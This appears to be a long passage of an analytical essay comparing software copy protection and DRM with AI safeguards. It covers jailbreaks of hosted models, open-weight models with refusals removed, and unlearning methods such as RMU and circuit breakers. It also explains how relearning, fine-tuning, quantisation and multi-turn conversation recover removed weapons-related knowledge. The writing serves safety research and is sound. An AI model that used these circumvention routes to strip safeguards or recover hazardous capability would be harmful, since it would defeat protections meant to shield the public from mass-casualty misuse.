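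This rules out a method that works for every program, but the program in the proof is contrived, and an ordinary licence check may be easier to hide. Cryptographers can already hide certain simple programs, such as one that checks a password, if some standard assumptions hold. They have also made progress towards a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that, when two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Roughly, this means the scrambled program reveals no more than any other program of similar size with the same function, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret will stay hidden. The known methods are far too slow for commercial software.

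Perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop copying either. A buyer could copy the scrambled program without understanding it, and could record a film as it played on the screen. Scrambling makes a licence check hard to remove, but the check must also test for something a copy lacks, such as a dongle or a reply from a server.

### Denuvo's shrinking lead

The best-known commercial lock of this kind is Anti-Tamper, from the Austrian company Denuvo. It makes a PC game's code hard to alter, so that hackers can't easily remove the game's DRM. According to the technology site tbreak, it launched in 2014 with the football game *FIFA 15*.

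Hackers at first needed months to break a game protected by Denuvo's copy protection lock. According to Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement*, the time needed fell to weeks, then days, and eventually games were broken on launch day. The company changed its sales pitch in response. By 2018, when TorrentFreak published *Denuvo Cites Huge Losses for AAA Game Not Using Its Anti-Piracy Tech*, Denuvo and its new owner, Irdeto, no longer presented the lock as unbeatable and emphasised the early sales it could protect.

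The decline wasn't steady, and the protection on many games lasted for months even after 2018. But around the start of 2026 hackers developed a general bypass, much of which could be reused from one game to the next. Kotaku's *Hackers Have Bypassed Denuvo DRM In Every Game* reported that by 27 April a community list of games with unbroken protection was empty. The list left out games that need a connection to the seller's server. PCGamesN's *Things go from bad to worse for Denuvo* reported that hackers soon bypassed the protection on virtual reality games too, which they had initially left alone.

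Users must weaken their own computers' security to run the bypass, and many prefer traditional cracks, which remove the lock from one game at a time. A hacker known as voices38 released five of these in a single day in September.

Irdeto promised countermeasures, but HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates As Hackers Crack Denuvo* warned that each one could also make things worse for paying customers. The publisher 2K reportedly made some of its games contact a server every two weeks, so players who stay offline longer can't play. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that another publisher removed the lock from its James Bond game in July, two months after launch.

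### What a temporary lock is worth

A lock that lasts only a few weeks can still pay for itself, because many games earn most of their money soon after release. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much Denuvo was worth to publishers.

He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated them from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of players. He then compared sales before and after each break in Denuvo's protection.

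The comparison could mislead if hackers went after certain games first, such as the most popular ones. Volckmann says in his abstract, quoted by TweakTown, that he used "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the timing is close to random, the games cracked early are otherwise similar to those cracked late. He found some support for this in that neither price nor user ratings explained how quickly a game was cracked, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*.

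WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates by the week in which the protection is cracked. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical game that would earn $50 million if its protection were not cracked.

| When hackers break the lock | Loss of total revenue | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | $10 million |
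| Six weeks after release | About 5% | $2.5 million |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero | Close to zero |

So a lock that holds for six weeks saves the hypothetical publisher $7.5 million compared with one that fails at once, even though hackers break both. After a break, the games lost roughly 19 percent of their revenue a week. If that rate stayed constant, a total loss of 5 percent from a break at week six would mean about a quarter of a game's revenue was still to come. By week twelve there was almost no revenue left to protect, and Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Players also dislike Denuvo's technical side effects, which is another reason to remove it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

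These figures are estimates based on a proxy for sales. heise online gives the loss over the first twelve weeks as 15 percent on average, with a median of 20 percent. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the comparison can't show how many customers the lock deterred, and the estimates don't subtract Denuvo's fee. Research on piracy in general is also inconclusive. A European Commission study cited in NYU JIPEL, a New York University law journal, seemed to find that piracy increases the consumption of games, but with a 45 percent margin of error.

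The period also matters, because the locks on most of the games in Volckmann's sample held for the first twelve weeks. If hackers can now bypass a lock on the day of release, his estimates imply that it saves the publisher very little. It would protect only the revenue from players who won't risk the bypass and wait for a traditional crack.

### Locks that lasted longer

Game consoles have done better than PCs. A modern console runs only programs that its manufacturer has digitally signed with a private key. The manufacturer keeps that key to itself, and the console checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to sign anything. Someone who takes the console apart won't find the private key, so they have to look for a flaw in the checking.

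The copy protection on Sony's PlayStation 3, which went on sale in November 2006, held for about four years, until a mistake by Sony exposed its private key. The Nintendo Switch's protection lasted about a year. In 2018 researchers announced a flaw in a part of its chip that no update could change, so Nintendo could fix it only in newly made consoles. Microsoft's Xbox One, by contrast, went at least ten years without a public break that let people play pirated games. A console maker controls the hardware, can require updates, and can ban a modified machine from its online services, none of which a DVD publisher could do.

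Sellers get stronger protection by keeping part of the product on their own servers. In an online game such as *World of Warcraft*, the seller's servers run the shared world, and the customer's computer mostly displays it. A pirate who copies everything on that computer still lacks the server software. Fans have built replacement servers for some games, but they had to write that software themselves, which took much more work than removing a copy-protection check.

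Whether a required server prevents copying depends partly on whether the program needs the work the server does. Electronic Arts' 2013 game *SimCity* required an internet connection, and the company said its servers did a significant part of the game's calculations. Within weeks a player showed that the game could run without them for long periods, and a year later the company released an offline mode. A required server also leaves customers dependent on the seller. When Ubisoft shut down the servers for its racing game *The Crew* in 2024, people who had bought it could no longer play.

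Satellite television companies had to give the same key to all their subscribers, possibly millions of homes, so as a compromise they changed the key every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues observed that a company's potential loss from piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key. Cable companies were safer because they could send separate signals to small groups more cheaply.

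Streaming services, such as Netflix from 2007 and Spotify from 2008, also keep their catalogues on their own servers, but they still have to send each film or song to the customer, who can copy it. Pirates continue to copy new series soon after release. The services succeeded anyway, largely because a subscription was cheap and easier to use than a pirate site.

### Selling music without locks

Biddle and colleagues expected convenience to matter more than security. A locked song costs money and does less than the free copy, so a stronger lock can make the legal product worse without making the pirated one harder to find. They concluded that a seller would probably earn more from unprotected music.

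In February 2007 Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, argued publicly that locks on music downloads achieved little when the record labels were selling most of their music on CDs with no lock. EMI dropped its locks on Apple's iTunes store that spring, at first for a higher price per song. In January 2009 Apple announced that all the major labels would do the same, and by April it had removed the locks from the store's whole music catalogue. Sales of recorded music kept falling for some years, then recovered as streaming subscriptions spread. The labels no longer depended on a lock to compete with piracy, though they hadn't stopped it.

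Subscription services still use DRM, partly because a subscriber could otherwise download the catalogue and cancel. Sellers could drop the locks on music that people bought outright because buyers were supposed to keep it.

### The law behind the locks

Copyright law already prohibited most of the copying that these locks were meant to prevent. In 1998 the United States added a second layer of protection with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Its section 1201 makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits making or distributing tools whose main purpose is to circumvent such measures or those that prevent copying. Deliberate violations for profit can lead to prison. Many other countries have similar laws.

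Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a lock doesn't have to be strong to receive legal protection. When film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, the defendants argued that CSS, the DVD encryption system, was too weak to count as effective protection. The judge rejected this argument in 2000 and ordered the magazine to remove the program. CSS therefore had legal protection in the United States even though it had already been broken. In Norway, courts acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who had helped write the program, twice in 2003.

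Denuvo now relies on the same section. In September 2026 it sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo can't sue for ordinary copyright infringement because it doesn't own the games, but that the DMCA lets anyone harmed by a circumvention sue. The case appears to be Denuvo's first of this kind in the United States. Denuvo doesn't know who voices38 is, so it will need account details from companies such as Reddit and Valve, which owns Steam. Even if it never identifies voices38, a judgment would make it easier to have download links removed.

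The lawsuit has had mixed results so far. Tagliaferri (2026) reported in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that one of the groups behind the general bypass shut down after the lawsuit, while other hackers carried on. Voices38 responded that "Everything will continue as normal," according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

Researchers who publish under their own names are easier to threaten than pirates, who can hide behind false ones. In April 2001 Felten's team withdrew a paper about the SDMI watermarks from a conference after the record industry warned that publication could expose them to legal action under the DMCA. The team sued for the right to publish and presented the paper that August, after the industry said it wouldn't object. In July the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas to speak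 about weaknesses in electronic books. A jury later acquitted his employer. That summer the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced he had broken HDCP but wouldn't publish his results, because he feared prosecution when he visited the United States.

This kind of silence can harm the public. In 2005 Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs whose copy protection secretly installed software that left customers' computers open to attack. Felten and his student Alex Halderman had found problems with the software, but told no one for several weeks while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA. In the meantime, another researcher exposed it, and Sony BMG recalled the discs.

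The DMCA has always had exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but they are narrow, and the one for testing requires the owner's permission. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions. One from 2015 allows people to circumvent locks on certain devices for good-faith security research, and later rounds widened and renewed it. It protects the research but not the distribution of tools. In 2024 researchers asked for a similar exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused, on the grounds that section 1201 wasn't their main obstacle. The researchers mostly feared that AI companies would close their accounts for breaking the terms of service.

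## How far does the comparison with copy protection carry?

The comparison with copy protection depends on how a developer releases its model, because copy protection worked much better for online games than for films on disc. Some people expect AI developers to have no more success than the film studios did. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that protecting the weights of leading models will become less important. He compares such protection with failed attempts to control cryptography, copied music and films, and the source code of the Unix operating system.

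| | Film on disc | Online game | Open-weight model with refusal training | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the protected thing? | Every buyer | The operator | Everyone who downloads the model | The developer |
| What must stay secret? | The key inside each player | The server software | Nothing, since the weights are public | The weights and, until the developer blocks them, working jailbreaks |
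| Can the owner update or withdraw it? | Only on new discs | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in new models | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Does one break serve everyone? | Yes, as an unlocked copy | Only until the operator fixes the flaw | Yes, as an altered copy | Only until the developer fixes the flaw, though users keep the answers |
| How much harm or loss can one success cause? | Lost sales | Lost subscriptions or spoiled games | Usually little, but at worst many deaths | The same, unless the developer notices in time |

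### The disc and the open-weight model

An open-weight model is much like a film on disc. The user has a complete copy, the developer can't recall it, and one person who removes the refusals can share the altered copy with everyone else. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that a single platform hosted more than 6,500 models without their safeguards in July.

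An open-weight model is in some ways worse protected than a disc. Somebody had to find the hidden key on a DVD, while refusal training hides nothing. Blu-ray owners had to accept new keys to watch the latest films, but an old model needs nothing more from its developer and will keep answering questions about chemistry however many safer models come out. Someone who runs it at home also leaves no trace, whereas people who share films can be traced because they have to make them available to others.

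### The online game and the hosted model

A hosted model is closer to an online game, because the operator keeps the essential part on its own servers. The operator can see what people do there, change the system and ban accounts.

Anthropic had to use this control in June 2026. Three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access to them. The ban included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that day.

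The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks that method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly a developer can withdraw and repair a hosted model than of how it would cope with a dangerous jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't have withdrawn and repaired an open-weight model this way, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

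The comparison with an online game is too favourable in one respect. A player who logs off takes away very little, but the user of a hosted model keeps its answers and can pass them on. In that way an answer is more like a streamed film. Users can also collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made by training one of Meta's open-weight models on answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca resembles the replacement servers that fans built for online games, except that training an imitation can take much less work than building a server.

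Muffett's comparison with copied music fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because many people had the music, while only the developer has a hosted model's weights. Biddle and colleagues argued that any widely distributed work will leak, but they excluded closely held secrets like these weights. Cryptography is a more worrying precedent for hosted models, because researchers outside government independently worked out much of what governments had tried to control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Even if a company guarded its weights perfectly, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities a year later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also compares open-weight models with encryption, and argues that closing access to them would, by itself, only move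 the security problem somewhere less visible.

### What a pirate wants and what an attacker needs

A film studio has to put the film on the disc, because that is what customers are paying for. AI developers have more choice, because very few of their customers need instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer could leave that knowledge out of a model if it knew how to do so without damaging the rest of the model. This option is less attractive in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

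Misusing a model can also be harder than pirating a film, because an attacker may need many correct answers and have no safe way to check them, while a pirate needs only one good copy and can immediately see whether it plays. Suppose a plan depends on 20 answers, each with a 90 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and being right. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If each answer had a 99 percent chance, the probability would be about 82 percent.

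In practice the chances aren't independent, because a universal jailbreak that works for one question will probably work for the others. The attacker can also ask the same question several times and compare the replies. Repeated questions give the developer of a hosted model more opportunities to notice the attack, but nobody monitors the questions put to an open-weight model. Some misuse also needs only one answer, such as a working program that exploits a software flaw.

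Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that takes some of these differences into account. They propose to score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. For an unlocked film, only the last of these would matter much, because the film is already ready to watch.

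Refusal is harder than copy protection in one respect, because a guardrail has to infer what the user intends to do, while a licence lock has to check whether the user has paid. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the context to block only the bad uses. For instance, a fraudulent email can be worded exactly like an honest one if the sender adds the deceptive part separately. Even a guardrail that nobody could bypass would therefore allow some misuse and refuse some legitimate work.

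The biggest difference is the possible harm. Piracy can't cost a studio more than the film would have earned, but the harm from the worst misuse of a model has no such limit. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

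This changes how we should judge partial success. Suppose a guardrail stops 99 attempts out of 100. If all 100 are frauds of about the same size, it prevents about 99 percent of the harm. But if one attempt could kill thousands of people, most of the harm depends on whether the guardrail stops that one, and the person behind it may well be the most skilled and patient of the hundred.

Far fewer people want to commit mass murder than want to pirate a film, but this helps less than it might because attackers don't have to break the safeguards themselves. Many people who dislike refusals, or who enjoy the challenge, will remove them and publish the result without intending any harm, and an attacker can then use their work.

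### What four weeks are worth

The locks on PC games were often worth buying even though they didn't last, because sales are concentrated in the first weeks. Suppose that a game's sales halve every week. The first week then accounts for half of all the copies it will ever sell, the second for a quarter, and so on. A lock that holds for four weeks protects

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16

or about 94 percent of lifetime sales.

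Suppose that a model's ability to help with some attack is equally dangerous in every week for five years, or about 260 weeks. A guardrail that holds for only the first four weeks covers about 1.5 percent of the danger. To cover 94 percent, it would have to hold for about four years and eight months. Even the 1.5 percent assumes that attackers who fail in the first month give up. They can wait until the guardrail fails, whereas a player who can't get a free copy at launch may buy the game or lose interest.

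But the danger needn't stay constant, because defenders can use the time to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. Suppose the fixes take ten weeks and then cut the weekly danger by 90 percent. If the danger starts at 1 unit a week, the total over 260 weeks without a guardrail is 10 + 250 × 0.1, or 35 units. A guardrail that holds for four weeks removes 4 of those units, or 11 percent, and one that holds for all ten weeks removes 10, or 29 percent. A short delay is therefore worth much more if defenders are already at work and can finish quickly.

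When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it tried to give defenders a head start by providing a few trusted organisations with the less restricted Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute has this kind of use in mind when it talks of an adaptation buffer. Such a buffer suits software, since companies can often correct a flaw within weeks. New vaccines and better controls on laboratory supplies take much longer, so a month's delay achieves less against biological attacks. And if open-weight models are less than a year behind, guardrails on hosted models can't delay attackers by much more than a year, however well they work.

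### Can a licence forbid misuse?

The law supported copy protection even when the technical locks were weak, and some developers hope licence terms can do something similar for open-weight models. When a US government agency asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta replied that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. Such terms typically forbid illegal activity, violence and harassment.

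Ordinary open-source licences don't let developers restrict how a model is used. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) explains that such restrictions contradict the freedoms that the open-source community values. Apache 2.0, one of the most popular licences, grants rights so broad that they leave no legal room for these restrictions, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Developers who want to forbid misuse have therefore written their own licences.

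It is doubtful how far a court would enforce the licence terms. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise prohibit, so it has little force if the developer has no copyright. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, think that model weights probably can't be copyrighted, because an automated process creates them and they are purely functional. No court has settled the question. The software that runs a model is more likely to have copyright protection, but users can easily switch to other software. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the DMCA would help, and its ban on circumvention is poorly suited to weights that can't be copyrighted.

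A developer could instead claim breach of contract, but only against people who agreed to the contract. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official source has to accept the terms. But people often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, so someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see them. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Courts would probably be more willing to enforce a narrow ban on harmful uses than a ban on copying or on building a competing model.

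Developers have hardly tried to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court over them, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the owners of websites that offered such images. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to sites with unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. A journalist at the news site Transformer, in *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, asked Meta how it enforced its terms, got no answer, and found no public case in which it had done so.

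The terms probably influence established companies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) expects private firms to comply because of the legal risk, much as companies mostly paid for their business software. A bank has a reputation to lose and can't easily hide from a lawsuit. But someone prepared to go to prison for an attack won't worry about breach of contract, and the developer may never learn that they used its model.

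A company that hosts its own model can enforce its terms by closing accounts, without going to court or needing a copyright in the model. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly, since a statute also applies to people who never accepted a licence. California's AI Transparency Act instead relies partly on licences. Developers must require licensees to preserve a model's ability to label the content it generates, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed this ability. But revoking the licence for an open-weight model doesn't delete anyone's copy, and if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the user may not have needed a licence.

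## Can dangerous knowledge be taken out of a trained model?

A jailbreak is much less useful against a model that lacks the knowledge an attacker wants. Unlearning methods alter a finished model's weights to remove chosen knowledge and keep everything else. Many appear to succeed when the only test is asking the model questions, but far fewer still pass after a little further training.

### What counts as forgetting

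Unlearning began as a way to delete data. Suppose a company trains a model on a dataset D and then has to remove one part of it, F, because of a privacy law or a copyright dispute. The surest remedy is to train again without F, but for a large model that is extremely expensive. Unlearning aims for the same result at a lower price:

Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

Training is partly random, so each side represents a range of possible models with different probabilities. Unlearning is exact if the two sides match, and approximate if they differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

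Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should keep the word for this goal. Papers now also use it for making certain outputs less likely, scrambling a model's internal processing of a subject, overwriting a fact, training refusals, and even adding filters. Yoon and colleagues object to the evidence rather than to these aims, because a model that refuses every question about F gets a perfect forgetting score but may have lost none of that knowledge.

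They want anyone who claims unlearning to name a reference model, ideally one retrained without F or else the best available substitute, and to measure how closely the unlearned model matches it. The comparison should include abilities that F gave the model indirectly, such as general skill at mathematics picked up from a set of worked solutions, and how easily the lost material returns with further training. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that neither refusal alone nor a change to the weights establishes removal.

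The strict definition is hard to apply to dangerous knowledge. Nobody can list every document that taught a model about explosives, and somebody has to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove too. A model retrained without one set of documents would meet the definition, but it might still be dangerous because it could have learned the same information from other documents.

Safety researchers therefore often use a different reference, called an oracle, which is a model trained on data with everything directly related to the unwanted capability perfectly filtered out. This gives a workable way to tell removal from suppression. If a developer has removed a capability, bringing it back should take about as much data, computing or money as teaching it to the oracle. If it takes much less, much of the capability was still there.

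### A test of weapons knowledge

Most experiments measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. They withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish and used them privately as a check. The two models they tested scored about as well on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

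Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46 percent on the test's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25 percent. A model can therefore do fairly well with little knowledge of biology. This flaw also makes very low scores hard to interpret. A capable model never trained on the subject might still beat guessing by favoring long answers, so an unlearned model that scores only 25 percent may have lost the ability to process the questions at all, not just the knowledge needed to answer them.

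Li and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the necessary knowledge. But a model that still has the knowledge would also score low if its processing were scrambled.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent is pretraining in reverse: it makes unwanted text less probable. The researcher feeds in a passage, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the passage's probability, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers that probability. The method minimises the average of log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the model assigns to an unwanted text x.

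The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the training has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. Researchers usually counter this by training on harmless text at the same time. A gentler variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), pushes less on a passage as its probability falls further below its original value.

Li and colleagues tried LLMU, a method that uses gradient ascent, on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The model's WMDP biology score fell only from 65.5 to 59.5 percent, while its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 45.2 percent. The model could also barely hold a conversation afterward.

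Their own approach, which became known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers that later layers use. RMU corrupts these representations for dangerous text and protects them for harmless text. It has a two-part loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

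L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over unwanted text

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over harmless text

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here h(x) is the current representation at one chosen layer and h₀(x) is the original model's representation at that layer. The vector u points in a random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight given to harmless text. Suppose a representation had only two numbers and dangerous text produced (3, 1). If c·u were (0, 10), training would move (3, 1) towards (0, 10), which the later layers can't use. Harmless text that produced (2, 5) should still produce something close to (2, 5).

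An early version, called CUT, used a direction meant to lead from expert to novice instead of a random one. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Li and colleagues also tried to read the right answers from the model's layers with linear probes and did only slightly better than chance. They concluded that the method did more than hide the knowledge superficially. But linear probes are simple, and a more complex method might still find the knowledge.

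### Training against the attacker

Circuit breaking uses a similar method to interrupt harmful answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples of harmful responses so that its representation of each would lie at right angles to the original one. The loss is the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero. It falls from 1 when nothing has changed to 0 at a right angle, and turning the representation further does not reduce it. A second loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals, and its weight rises from zero during training until it equals that of the first. If someone gets past the model's refusals, the harmful answer should break down as the model begins to write it.

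In one 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 76.7 to 9.8 percent, averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack, and barely changed the model's conversational ability. None of the attacks involved fine-tuning. The results show that harmful answers became harder to get, but not whether the model still had the underlying knowledge.

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to resist harmful changes to its internal representations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which an automated adversary looks for a small change to these representations that makes a harmful response as likely as possible. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired response despite that change. Because the adversary acts directly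 on the representations, it can stand in for many different requests that would have a similar effect. Sheshadri and colleagues added this step to RMU and two other unlearning methods, and found that the models then needed substantially more examples to relearn the unlearned material.

To train a model for tamper resistance, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it, measures how much of the blocked capability returns, and adjusts the starting weights so that less returns next time. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied this kind of training to both weapons knowledge and refusals, and reported that its method was the first to withstand the attacks the researchers considered. The model may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning that differs from the simulated attacks.

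### How much comes back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied RMU to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model's score on the computer-security part of WMDP fell from 57.6 to 28.7 percent. Further training on related material raised it to 54.6 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the loss. That training had largely left out the tested facts, so the model could hardly have learned the answers from it, and most of them must have survived in its weights. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which more than 88 percent of the supposedly removed knowledge came back.

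Xiao and colleagues also point to evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could therefore restore dangerous knowledge without intending to.

They explain the quick return by the shape of the model's representations, which vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones, and so does relearning. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses is roughly

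1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2 percent along the second.

Knowledge can also return when people compress a model to save memory. They often round its weights to 4-bit numbers, which allow only 16 values each. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared the gap between neighbouring values with the changes six unlearning methods had made to the weights. The typical change was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap, so most weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. With the methods that had achieved meaningful forgetting, compression restored up to about 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy.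 The return may have been only partial because a weight already near the boundary between two values can still cross it. The paper cites an earlier study that reported recovery of up to 83 percent.

Researchers solved this problem by concentrating the changes in about 3 percent of the weights and making each change large enough to survive rounding. Compression then lowered the score on dangerous questions by another 4 points. The changes may still not survive fine-tuning, however, because it can move a weight back by any amount.

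Sometimes the knowledge can be recovered without changing the weights. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, answers that seemed lost in single questions often resurfaced in ordinary conversation. RMU held up better, but it also made the model less responsive to what the user said. Pan and Wang suspect that the model had become rigid about the whole subject without losing the knowledge.

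### Damage to harmless knowledge

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues reported that their method removed introductory virology and computer security along with the dangerous material. A general test like MMLU can miss this loss because few of its questions cover subjects close to the dangerous ones.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, a paper for a conference next year, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) measured the damage with 100 harmless questions on the biology closest to WMDP's and 100 on computer security. They also attacked each unlearned model in several ways and recorded its highest score on the dangerous questions. The table gives their biology results for RMU and NPO, in percent.

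| Model | Dangerous questions | Highest score under attack | MMLU | Nearby harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| with RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| with NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| with RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| with NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |

With RMU, Zephyr-7B lost only about 1 point on MMLU but 51 points on the nearby questions. On Llama-3-8B, RMU resisted the attacks best, but it left the model no better than guessing on harmless biology and cut its MMLU score by a third. NPO damaged harmless knowledge about as badly and failed to resist the attacks.

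The biology figures need some caution. An AI model wrote the questions, and only that model and two other AI models checked them. The computer-security questions were also checked by a human expert. It is also odd that a fairly small model answered all 100 supposedly expert biology questions correctly. They may be easier than Diamant and colleagues intended, or contain clues to the right answer. Even so, a fall from near-perfect scores to guessing means the model lost an ability it had, and there was similar damage on the computer-security questions. In that subject, one method lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 6 points on MMLU and by 59 on the nearby questions.

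### Moving the good behaviour to a new model

A model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned a skill and still retain most of the underlying capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they trained both models further on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

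They also trained a network with random starting weights to reproduce the oracle's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. An experiment with multiplication and division as the unwanted skill gave the same result. Matching outputs, however closely, therefore cannot establish that knowledge has been removed. Yoon and colleagues' standard needs its test of how easily the lost material can be recovered, because the bilingual model could have met the standard's other requirements.

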